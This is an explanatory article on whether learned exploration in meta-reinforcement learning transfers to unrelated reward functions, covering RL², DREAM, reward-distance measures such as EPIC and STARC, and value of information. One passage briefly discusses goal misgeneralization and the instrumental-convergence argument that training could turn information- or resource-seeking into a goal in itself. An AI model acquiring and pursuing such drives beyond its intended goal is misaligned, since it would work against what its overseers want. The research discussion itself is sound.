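# Whether learned exploration transfers across unrelated reward functions

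## What it means for exploration to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The reward function determines the reward for each state or action, and so defines the agent's goal. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

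An agent in an unfamiliar environment can exploit, which means acting on what it already knows, or explore, which means acting to learn something about the environment or the goal. A cook making an omelette in someone else's kitchen has the same choice between using the small pan on the stove and first checking the cupboards for a better one. Checking the cupboards takes time now but may help later, depending on how long the cook is staying and what the household will want to eat.

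Exploration transfers if an agent that learned to explore for one set of goals still explores, and still finds what it needs, under a reward function unlike any in its training. People rarely explore at random. Someone who has cooked in twenty kitchens looks for pans near the stove and skips the bookshelf. An agent can learn similar habits by training on many tasks, where a task is an environment together with a reward function. If the cook is then asked to check the same kitchens for fire hazards, the pans hardly matter, but the cable behind the fridge does.

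### Learning to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from its own experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as two nested loops. The outer loop is a slow training algorithm that improves the agent across all the training tasks. The inner loop is whatever the agent does within a single task to adapt to it. The survey's running example is a robot chef that practises in many kitchens so that it can find its way around a customer's kitchen in a few attempts.

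*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the first and simplest methods, which uses a recurrent neural network. The network's memory is its hidden state, a list of numbers it carries from one step to the next. At the start of each training trial, the program draws a task at random from the training distribution and clears the hidden state. The agent then plays several episodes of that task, each from a fresh starting point, and keeps its hidden state between episodes. At every step, the network takes in the environment's current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag for whether the episode has ended. It then updates the hidden state and outputs the next action.

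The outer loop then adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, it maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]\Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights, M for a task from the training distribution p(M), and τ for the agent's experience in one trial. H is the number of episodes in a trial, T the number of steps in an episode, r_t the reward at step t, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Whatever the agent learns about a new task from then on, it holds in the hidden state.

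This formula has no term that rewards exploration itself. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the need to explore in RL² as implicit, because information gathered early raises the reward of later episodes. In a maze experiment by Duan and colleagues, for example, the agent received +1 for reaching a hidden target and lost 0.04 per time step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. The maze and target stayed fixed for the whole trial, so the best strategy was to search efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target afterwards.

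Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. With ten arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected 83.5 units of reward on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is close to optimal here. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network reached the Gittins level when it trained by imitating Gittins play, so the shortfall came from the outer loop, not from a limit on what the network could represent.

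All of these test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. Duan and colleagues describe that distribution as the prior they want to distil into the agent, and the learned exploration seems to fit it closely. On small random environments with only ten episodes per trial, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. They attribute this to the trained agent exploiting sooner, since ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such an environment. With 100 episodes, the best hand-designed method did better. Results like these show that an agent can learn to explore well on tasks like those it was trained on, but not how it behaves when the reward is of another kind.

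MAML, an alternative to RL², changes the weights in its inner loop by ordinary gradient steps. According to Beck and colleagues, gradient steps need more experience but can in principle make progress on any task, whereas a memory-based agent such as RL² adapts within a few steps but often does badly outside its training distribution. In their example, a memory-based chef that never encountered a stove in training is unlikely to work out how to use one.

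### Gathering information and using it

Exploration earns no reward unless the agent can use what it finds. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot chef is rewarded for finding ingredients only if it can already cook with them, and it can learn to cook only once it has found them. Early in training it can do neither well, so even a good search leads to a bad meal, and the low reward causes the outer loop to train the agent not to search.

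*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) demonstrates this failure in a bandit problem where the first arm's reward is always above average but never the highest. An untrained agent does not reliably return to the best arm after finding it, so trying other arms lowers its total reward, and training teaches it to stay with the first. RL² ended with an average of 56.1, while Norman and Clune's method, which trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, reached 127.7. Training on total reward can therefore teach an agent to avoid exploring, even when the training is varied and exploring is the best long-run strategy.

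Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, also separates exploration from exploitation. During training, each kitchen has an identifying label. The exploitation policy receives the label, so it can learn to cook in that kitchen without searching. A limit on how much information passes through from the label removes whatever cooking does not require. The exploration policy then learns to collect only observations from which the remaining information can be recovered. On their benchmarks, DREAM obtained 90% more reward than earlier methods, some of which wasted effort on information irrelevant to the task.

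Whether information has "no bearing" depends on the training goals, though. DREAM optimizes for the value of information (the extra expected reward an observation makes possible under a particular reward function) rather than information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty whatever the goal. A chef trained this way would ignore the frayed cable behind the fridge, which is the right choice until the reward function changes to include finding frayed cables.

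Tests of transfer need to separate gathering information from using it, because an agent can fail under a new reward in either way. It may gather the wrong information, or it may gather the right information and fail to use it. The final score does not distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to examine the exploration itself, for instance by measuring its coverage (the share of possible states or goals that the agent reaches while exploring), or give the agent's observations to a competent planner and see how well the planner does with them.

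### Three readings of "the agent learned to explore"

There are at least three accounts of what an agent has learned when it explores well on its training tasks, and they lead to different predictions for the fire inspection.

An agent may have learned a routine tied to its reward family, the set of reward functions from which the designers drew the training tasks. Beck and colleagues use a toy problem in which the goal lies at an unknown point on a circle around the agent's starting position. The sensible way to explore is to walk round the circle, and an agent can learn to do that without learning anything about search in general. If the goal is then placed twice as far away, an agent that learned only this routine would probably walk the old circle again or behave incoherently.

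The agent may instead have learned a skill that serves any goal, which is to work out what information the current goal depends on, find it, and then stop searching. If so, under an unfamiliar reward it should search in new places, search more when information would help more, and not search at all when there is nothing useful to learn.

The most ambitious account is that training has produced a general drive to seek information, whatever the goal and even when the information does not help. An agent with this drive would keep investigating after it had everything it needed, and would give up some reward to do so. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that provides a precedent, though with objects instead of information. The agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box.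 Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered boxes in testing, the agent kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

These three accounts are hard to tell apart because they often make the same predictions. A held-out reward is a reward function that the designers use only for testing, and it may lie inside or outside the reward family. Inside the family, all three accounts predict competent exploration, so success there doesn't show which is right. Outside it, a skill and a drive both predict exploration wherever information is useful. Their predictions differ only where information is useless or gathering it reduces reward. Even an agent that explores in those cases may not have a drive, since it may simply be repeating old movements, like the inspector who opens the pan cupboards. Stronger evidence would be an agent seeking out things that are new to it and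 that its training never rewarded it for finding.

The distinction has drawn interest because of an argument about advanced AI. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, since the same means serve many ends. Ngo and colleagues add that training tends to reinforce goals that are consistently correlated with reward across tasks, so a useful means, such as acquiring resources, could become a goal in itself. Finding things out is also useful for many purposes, so it could plausibly become a goal in the same way, and researchers can already study this possibility in small agents.

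### How the agent finds out its goal

An agent can find out about an unfamiliar reward function in different ways, and how it does so determines what there is to explore. Unfamiliar reward functions are a practical concern because, as Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, training environments are becoming easy to generate, but it is still hard to anticipate every objective someone may later give an agent.

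The simplest approach is to give the agent a description of its task. Beck and colleagues treat this setting, multi-task reinforcement learning, as an easier version of meta-RL because the agent doesn't have to discover the task. On the circle, an agent with the goal's coordinates walks straight there. It may still have to explore its surroundings, as a cook with an order for an omelette still has to find the eggs. The agent also has to be able to interpret the description. If the training goals were merely numbered, it couldn't work out what to do from a new number.

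In RL² the agent gets no description of the goal and infers it from the rewards it receives, which is why the network takes the last reward as an input. The agent must therefore explore to discover what is rewarded as well as where things are. This means it may also fail by reaching the rewarding state and receiving the reward but not adapting, because it never learned to represent a goal of that kind. Inferring a goal from rewards does not always involve exploration. Grigsby and colleagues contrast meta-RL, where the agent collects its own small set of experiences, with the usual form of zero-shot reinforcement learning, where it infers the goal from a large dataset that someone else has collected and labelled with rewards. Success with such a dataset is evidence that the agent can pursue an unfamiliar goal, but not that it can explore to find one.

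The agent can also explore first and learn the goal afterwards, which is called reward-free reinforcement learning. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) divides it into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records states and actions but sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must produce a near-optimal policy from the recorded data alone. Success is measured by how few exploration episodes the agent needs. The algorithm in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) guarantees that one dataset will serve any number of later reward functions, including ones chosen after seeing earlier results. Because the agent has no goal while it explores, it must cover whatever any later goal might require.

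## How to measure how unrelated two reward functions are

A paper could report success on a held-out reward whether its agent found the usual goal in an unfamiliar spot or searched well for something that had never earned it a reward. The second result is stronger evidence that exploration transfers. To compare such results, researchers have to say how much the held-out reward differs from the training rewards, preferably with a number.

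### Degrees of novelty

The mildest change is a new parameter value, such as a new angle for a goal that always lies on the same circle. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates interpolation, where test values fall between the training values, from extrapolation, where they fall outside. Doubling the circle's radius is extrapolation. So is a navigation test by Grigsby and colleagues, in which agents cross a windy plane towards a goal that lies in the upper-left quadrant only in testing.

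A held-out reward can also combine familiar elements in a new way. An agent that has earned reward for putting a sphere near a cube and a pyramid near a slab might now have to put the sphere near the slab. Some new combinations are harder than others. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a grid world where the agent merges and transforms objects to produce a goal object. Swapping the objects in a recipe keeps the steps in the same order. Changing the recipe's structure alters which intermediate products the agent needs and when. Seth and colleagues consider structural changes the strongest test of whether learning transfers to new combinations.

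The next step is a new kind of task, such as the five robot-arm tasks that the Meta-World benchmark keeps out of training. These still tend to reward familiar things, like moving an object to a target. A larger step is a reward that depends on features that never affected reward in training. The cook who starts checking for fire hazards faces this kind of change, because the state of the cables never affected the omelette. Finally, the new reward may be the opposite of the old one, so that whatever used to increase reward now reduces it.

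Real tests often mix these degrees. Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker only on a reward for walking, then tested it on tasks that included running, crouching and walking backward. Walking backward reverses the direction rewarded in training, but the walker still has to stay on its feet. Verbal labels can't measure how much of the old reward still applies in a case like this.

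### Counting disagreements

The simplest numerical measure comes from XLand, a large space of simulated 3D games that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A goal in XLand is a logical formula made of predicates, which are statements about the world such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". The player earns 1 at every step at which the formula is true and 0 otherwise. A predicate state lists which predicates are true and which are false at a given moment. The distance between two goals is the share of predicate states on which they disagree:

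$$\|g_i-g_j\|=\frac{\#\{\phi(s): r_{g_i}(s)\neq r_{g_j}(s)\}}{N_\phi}$$

Here φ(s) is the predicate state of the world when it is in state s, r_g is the reward under goal g, and N_φ is the number of predicate states that can occur.

Three independent predicates A, B and C give eight possible states. The goals "A and B" and "A and C" differ in only two of them: the state where A and B are true but C is false, and the state where A and C are true but B is false. Their distance is therefore 2/8, or 0.25. A goal and its negation differ in all eight states, so their distance is 1.

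The measure can be computed from the formulas alone, but it makes goals that are satisfied in few states look similar. The goals "A, B and C are all true" and "A, B and C are all false" can never be satisfied at the same time, yet their distance is also 0.25, because they agree on the six states where neither is satisfied. With a hundred predicate states, two goals each satisfied in a different single state would have a distance of only 0.02. The measure also gives every predicate state the same weight, however rarely an agent would reach it.

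Stooke and colleagues connect this distance to exploration. They define a game's exploration difficulty as the share of predicate states in which no player earns reward, and they prove that the difficulties of two games never differ by more than the distance between them. A small edit to a goal therefore can't turn a reward that players often find by chance into a very rare one. But the result covers how often rewards occur but not where players find them. For example, "A and B" and "A and C" both have a difficulty of 0.75 for a single player, yet if B involves a sphere upstairs and C a cube in the cellar, the player has to search in different places.

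### Correlating rewards with EPIC

XLand's metric works for goals that are either met or not. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance for rewards of any size, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They wanted to check reward functions learned from human data without first training an agent on them.

Two reward functions can look very different and still favour the same behaviour, which makes it difficult to measure how unrelated they are. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount factor. Φ is rather like a height map. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for descending, and over a long route these changes cancel except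 for a term that depends on the starting point, which the agent can't change.

EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S and S′ are randomly drawn states and A is a randomly drawn action. If shaping has raised the potential of s, it has lowered the first term and raised the average that the formula adds back, so the two effects cancel. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over some chosen distribution of transitions (the coverage distribution) and converts it to a distance:

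$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposed rewards have a distance of 1.

In one small grid world, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version of it that looked quite different. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27 even though the same route is best for both when the agent moves reliably. You could not detect this difference by watching trained agents in that setting. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under Cliff moves away from the edge, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of losing 4.

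The table applies the Pearson formula to the toy goals from the previous section, leaving out the step that removes shaping.

| Pair of goals | XLand distance | Correlation | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" / "A and C" | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| "A" / "B" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| all true / all false | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.76 |
| "A" / "not A" | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The correlation separates the pair that never pays together from the pair that often does, which XLand's metric puts at the same distance.

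EPIC pairs states at random, so it needs reward values for transitions that may never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function is often inaccurate on such transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The distance proposed in that paper, SRRD, adds further averaging terms so that it still works on sparse samples. Transfer experiments with hand-written rewards in a simulator suffer less from this problem, since the designer can evaluate the reward anywhere.

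### What STARC guarantees

A distance between reward functions is more useful if it puts an upper limit on regret, the reward an agent loses by following the wrong one. Gleave and colleagues proved such a limit for optimal policies, proportional to the EPIC distance multiplied by the overall size of the reward function. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object to measuring regret against that size. If the best possible policy earns 10 and the worst earns 9, an agent that loses 1 has lost everything that was at stake, although 1 may be small compared with the numbers in the reward function.

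Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), all computed in three steps. The first step removes shaping, as EPIC does, and also removes differences that average out over chance. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a payment of 1 in each room is worth the same on average as a payment of 2 in one room and nothing in the other. One function that removes both is

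$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where S′ is the next state, drawn according to how the environment really behaves, and V^π(s) is the reward that some fixed policy π expects to collect from s onward. The second step divides the result by its own length, which removes differences of scale. The third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

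Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance built this way is sound. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the first reward function and J₂(π) for the same under the second. Soundness means that there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

If an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ scores higher under the second reward function, the distance d limits how much it can lose under the first, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies. This guarantee covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. STARC distances are also complete, meaning there is a matching lower limit. If two rewards are far apart, some switch that is harmless or beneficial under one causes a large loss under the other. EPIC has neither property. Skalse and colleagues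 show that it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, whereas a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the rankings in the given environment agree.

Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same norms. However, STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, and Nyanhongo and colleagues complain that estimating V^π can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to make unnecessary. Estimates in larger environments are also noisy. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, where the true value is 0. The estimated distance from the original reward was 1.38 for a random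 reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but their exact values are not safe to use.

### Unrelated is not the same as opposed

EPIC assigns the greatest distance to opposed rewards and a distance of 0.71 to unrelated ones. Someone who tests transfer to an unrelated reward by picking the most distant one available will therefore end up with the negative of the training reward. That reward is closely related to the original, because the same features matter under both and changing the sign of one gives the other.

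Even exactly opposite reward functions can make the same exploration worthwhile. Suppose an agent must leave a room by one of two doors, and an object is equally likely to be behind either. If the object is a prize with reward 1, the agent gets 0.5 on average by guessing and 1 if it knows where the prize is. If the object is a trap with reward −1, the agent gets −0.5 on average by guessing and 0 if it knows where the trap is. In both cases, finding out where the object is is worth up to 0.5. This depends on the agent having to choose a door. If it can stay in the room, it can avoid the trap without knowing where it is, so only the prize is worth locating.

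Hide and seek, one of the games Stooke and colleagues describe, is similar. The seeker earns reward while it can see the hider, and the hider earns reward the rest of the time, so the distance between their goals is 1. But each does better if it knows where the other is.

Nearly identical rewards can also require different searches. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent searching for the goal has no reason to look there, but under Mirage that spot has the highest reward in the maze. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 when measured on the movements of a random policy, and 0.00005 on those of an expert policy. It rose to 0.397 when they mixed the two policies,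 because the mixture often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal. The distance therefore reveals the difference only if the data already include the place the agent would have to discover.

Two reward functions at a distance of exactly 0 can still require different exploration, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can change how easily an agent finds it. An agent like RL², which infers its goal from the rewards it receives, has to search when only reaching the goal is rewarded. If shaping adds a small reward for every step towards the goal, the agent can follow those rewards. STARC's guarantees compare policies by the reward they obtain and don't cover how hard a good policy is to find.

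### Measuring overlap in the information needed

Recent work on task similarity offers measures that don't start from the reward function. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides similarity measures into model-based ones, which compare the environments' states, transitions and rewards, and performance-based ones, which compare policies or measure how much learning one task speeds up another. It concludes that a single comprehensive measure is hard to find. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate policy on each of ten robot tasks and compares how training changes the network's weights. Tasks with similar weight changes tended to show similar patterns of transfer, with a mean correlation of 0.504 (ranging from 0.224 to 0.794 across tasks). *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement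 Learning* (2025) derives limits on how well a meta-trained agent generalises when the training and test distributions of tasks differ.

None of these measures isolates exploration. Those based on transfer are also circular here, because they define tasks as similar when transfer occurs between them, which makes transfer between dissimilar tasks impossible by definition.

A more suitable tool comes from Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, who ask whether the data that one policy gathers could stand in for the data that another would have gathered. They call the shortfall the deficiency:

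$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_{G}\,\sup_{Q}\,d_{TV}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big)$$

E is the data we have, T is the data we want, and Q is a possible world. G is any procedure, possibly randomised, that converts E into T without knowing which world is real. The total variation distance d_TV is 0 when the converted data have exactly the right probabilities and 1 when they never match the data we want. The deficiency is the error of the best procedure in its worst world.

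Their example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that shows random digits and colours according to a known rule. An agent that inspected can simulate the display, so its data can replace the player's. The player's data can't replace the inspector's, because however long the alarm stays silent, it might still ring later. The deficiency of the player's data for determining whether the alarm will ever ring therefore stays at one half.

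Applied to transfer, E could be the data from a good search under the training reward and T the data from a good search under the held-out reward. A low deficiency in both directions would mean that the two rewards call for much the same evidence. The test is strict, though, since it asks for everything in the other agent's history, including details that don't affect reward. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses a narrower idea, the learning target, which specifies what information an agent should give priority to. A more practical measure in the same spirit uses the competent planner mentioned earlier:

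$$\text{overlap}=\frac{V(D_{\text{train}})-V(\varnothing)}{V(D_{\text{test}})-V(\varnothing)}$$

V is the planner's expected reward under the held-out reward function. The planner receives data from a good search for the training reward (D_train), data from a good search for the held-out reward (D_test), or no data (∅). The overlap is 1 for the two doors. It would be close to 0 if a fire inspector used a cook's notes on the pans. If the denominator is 0, information is useless under the held-out reward. These cases are worth testing separately because they can help distinguish exploration as a skill from exploration as a drive.

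### What a transfer study should report

A study should report the distance from the held-out reward to the nearest training reward, because an average distance across a broad family of rewards can hide a training reward that nearly duplicates the held-out one. It should also name the distance measure and the coverage distribution, and report the overlap in information. If that overlap is near 1, a high score on a distant reward may show only that the agent repeated its old search and used what it found for the new reward.

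The score also needs two baselines. A random policy shows how much an agent would find by accident, which in a small environment can be nearly everything. An agent with a novelty bonus, an intrinsic reward for unfamiliar states or observations, shows what generic curiosity achieves without meta-training. If this second baseline matches the meta-trained agent, the learned exploration has added nothing.

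A single bonus is not enough as a baseline, however. In the alarm example, Viteri and colleagues proved that a common count-based bonus favours the random display over the inspection whenever the agent collects it for 64 steps or more, because the display keeps producing varied observations. Beating that bonus in an environment with a source of noise would therefore be a weak result. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) tested eleven exploration methods on five sudden changes to an environment, including lava changing from deadly to harmless and the reverse. Methods that explicitly encourage diversity or add randomness helped most consistently, but the features that mattered most depended on the type of change.

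Comparing the agent with one trained from scratch on the held-out reward shows whether the earlier training helped. Seth and colleagues measure transfer as the success rate at the start of a new set of tasks minus the rate at the end of the old one. A gap near zero could mean either good transfer or easy new tasks, and testing a newly initialised agent would show whether the tasks are easy. The comparison can also reveal negative transfer, in which old knowledge makes the agent perform worse than one starting from scratch. *FAST* (2025), a method for choosing which earlier tasks to learn from, treats this as a risk when tasks have little in common. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, set a related standard for agents that learn throughout their lives. Such an agent should be able to learn facts and abilities before any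 task rewards them, and then put them to use quickly once a task does.

Even if a meta-trained agent clearly outperforms the agent trained from scratch, the advantage may not come from learned exploration. The meta-trained agent may simply move better or recognise objects faster. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests exploration separately by swapping exploration strategies while keeping the learning method the same. On sequences of ten and twenty tasks, strategies informed by earlier learning helped four of the five methods it tried, mostly by improving transfer to new tasks. An experimenter could test a meta-trained agent in the same way by replacing only its early, information-gathering actions with those of a random or novelty-seeking policy, then letting it continue from there.

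## Why the best way to explore depends on the goals expected

Suppose a prize is in one of eight closed boxes, and an agent has to find it by opening them one at a time. In training, the designers always put the prize in one of boxes 1 to 4, each equally often. An agent that has learned this opens those four first and needs 2.5 openings on average. If the designers then move the prize to one of boxes 5 to 8, the agent opens four empty boxes first and needs 6.5 openings on average. An agent without this experience, which opens the boxes in random order, needs 4.5 on average wherever the prize is.

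If the rules allow only four openings, the trained agent goes from always succeeding to never succeeding.

| Agent | Prize in boxes 1 to 4 | Prize in boxes 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on boxes 1 to 4 | 2.5 openings, 100% success within four | 6.5 openings, 0% success within four |
| Random order | 4.5 openings, 50% success within four | 4.5 openings, 50% success within four |

The trained agent has learned to explore by opening boxes 1 to 4 first. This strategy is optimal on its training tasks, but it causes the agent to fail on the others.

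### Planning with a belief

The standard way to define the best exploration is with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Beck and colleagues describe in their survey. An ordinary Markov decision process models one known task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The Bayes-adaptive version pairs each state s with a belief b, a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might be facing. The belief starts as the task prior. After every step, the agent updates it with Bayes' rule, making tasks under which the latest state and reward were likely more probable and the others less probable.

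The agent doesn't know which reward function applies, so the process credits each action with its average reward under the current belief:

$$R^{+}(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim b}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

With k steps left, the most reward the agent can expect to collect is

$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R^{+}(s,b,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(s',b')\big]\Big]$$

where s′ and b′ are the next state and the next belief. Because the next belief appears in the formula, the agent takes into account what it will learn from an action as well as what the action earns. A policy that achieves this maximum from the start is Bayes-optimal for the prior.

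In the box problem, suppose that finding the prize gives a reward of 1, m boxes are equally likely to hold it, and the agent has k openings left, where k is no larger than m. The next opening finds the prize with probability 1/m. Otherwise, m − 1 boxes and k − 1 openings remain. The formula then gives V = k/m. With four openings, V is 4/4 for an agent that expects the prize in boxes 1 to 4, and 4/8 for one that considers all eight boxes equally likely.

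The calculation includes no bonus for exploring. Opening an empty box helps only because it leaves fewer boxes to search. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make the same point about an empty section of a maze. They also show that the best policy may be not to explore at all. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that offers a guaranteed meal. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has better food, but going to look uses energy. The caterpillar should check the bush if later meals count nearly as much as the next one, but stay on the weed if they count much less, even though it may then never discover the best place to eat.

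### What an observation is worth

Now add a lamp to the room with the boxes. It lights up a wall that is equally likely to be any of eight colours, and the colour has nothing to do with where the prize is. Write M for whatever the agent is uncertain about, Y for an observation, and a for the decision the agent makes afterwards. The information gain from Y is

$$IG(Y)=H(M)-\mathbb{E}_Y\big[H(M\mid Y)\big]$$

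where H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits. The value of information is

$$VOI(Y)=\mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a,M)\mid Y]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a,M)]$$

This is the average reward from deciding after seeing Y, minus the reward from deciding without it. Unlike information gain, it depends on R.

The lamp reveals which of eight equally likely colours the wall is, so its information gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Knowing the colour doesn't help the agent choose a box, so the lamp's value under the box reward is 0. If the agent instead earns 1 for naming the colour, using the lamp rather than guessing raises its probability of success from 1/8 to 1, so the same 3 bits have a value of 7/8.

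By comparison, opening one box when all eight are equally likely gives only about 0.54 bits. If the agent may open one box before it has to claim one, doing so doubles its chance of getting the prize, from 1/8 to 1/4. An agent that maximised information gain would choose the lamp over the box, even though only the box helps it find the prize. Beck and colleagues give the similar example of a robot chef that studies the decorations on a kitchen wall.

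*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows how far information gain and value can differ. The paper is about how a search algorithm should allocate limited computation, but the formulas are the same. Information gain equals value when the agent's job is to state probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them. Under other scoring rules, choosing the most informative observation can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. But if the possible losses are bounded and depend only on the quantity in question, an observation that carries little information about that quantity can't have much value.

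An observation can also concern the goal directly and still be worthless. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes an exercise in which a second independent observation of a signal adds nothing to the first. For example, suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and each tip about its location is independently correct 70% of the time. An agent that follows one tip succeeds 70% of the time. If a second tip agrees, the agent keeps its choice. If it disagrees, the boxes are equally likely and switching doesn't help, so the success rate stays at 70%. A third tip raises it to 78.4% because the agent can then follow the majority. An agent that looked only one observation ahead would stop after the first tip, whereas one that considered how later tips could change its beliefs would ask for two more if the higher success rate were worth the extra observations.

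These calculations bear on whether training could produce a general drive to seek information. Suppose switching on the lamp uses up one of the four openings. In training, an agent that always switched it on would find the prize 75% of the time instead of 100%, so training on total reward would discourage the habit. If the lamp uses up no openings, agents that switch it on earn as much as agents that don't, and training favours neither. A drive to seek information could therefore survive where seeking it doesn't reduce reward, but we have no reason to expect one from the formula for total reward.

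Even an agent with such a drive might not look in the right box, because the information it expects to gain also depends on its prior. An agent that is certain box 5 is empty expects 0 bits from opening it. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) train agents to gather information with no task reward, and also aim for good exploration in new environments drawn from the training distribution.

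### How meta-training approximates the best policy

Finding a Bayes-optimal policy directly means planning over every belief the agent might come to hold, which Beck and colleagues consider intractable for all but the simplest problems. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that memory-based meta-training, which RL² uses, approximates the same policy without calculating any beliefs.

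Consider every training trial in which the agent has opened boxes 1 and 2 and found them empty. In half of these trials the prize is in box 3, and in the other half it is in box 4. A network that has to predict where the prize is does best, at this point, by giving each box a probability of one half. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but the network doesn't need to apply the rule, because the training trials already come in the right proportions. In general, after observations x₁ to x_{t−1}, the next one occurs in training with probability

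$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

where θ is the hidden task. The first factor in the sum is the Bayesian belief about the task, so a network that matches these frequencies behaves as though it had computed that belief.

An agent that acts is trained to maximize total reward rather than prediction accuracy. The policy with the highest average reward over the training tasks is, by definition, Bayes-optimal for the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues describe it as "tailored specifically to the given task distribution". A trained agent follows this policy only if its network can represent it and training finds it, which they call a very strong assumption. The assumption failed in Norman and Clune's bandit, where RL² learned not to explore.

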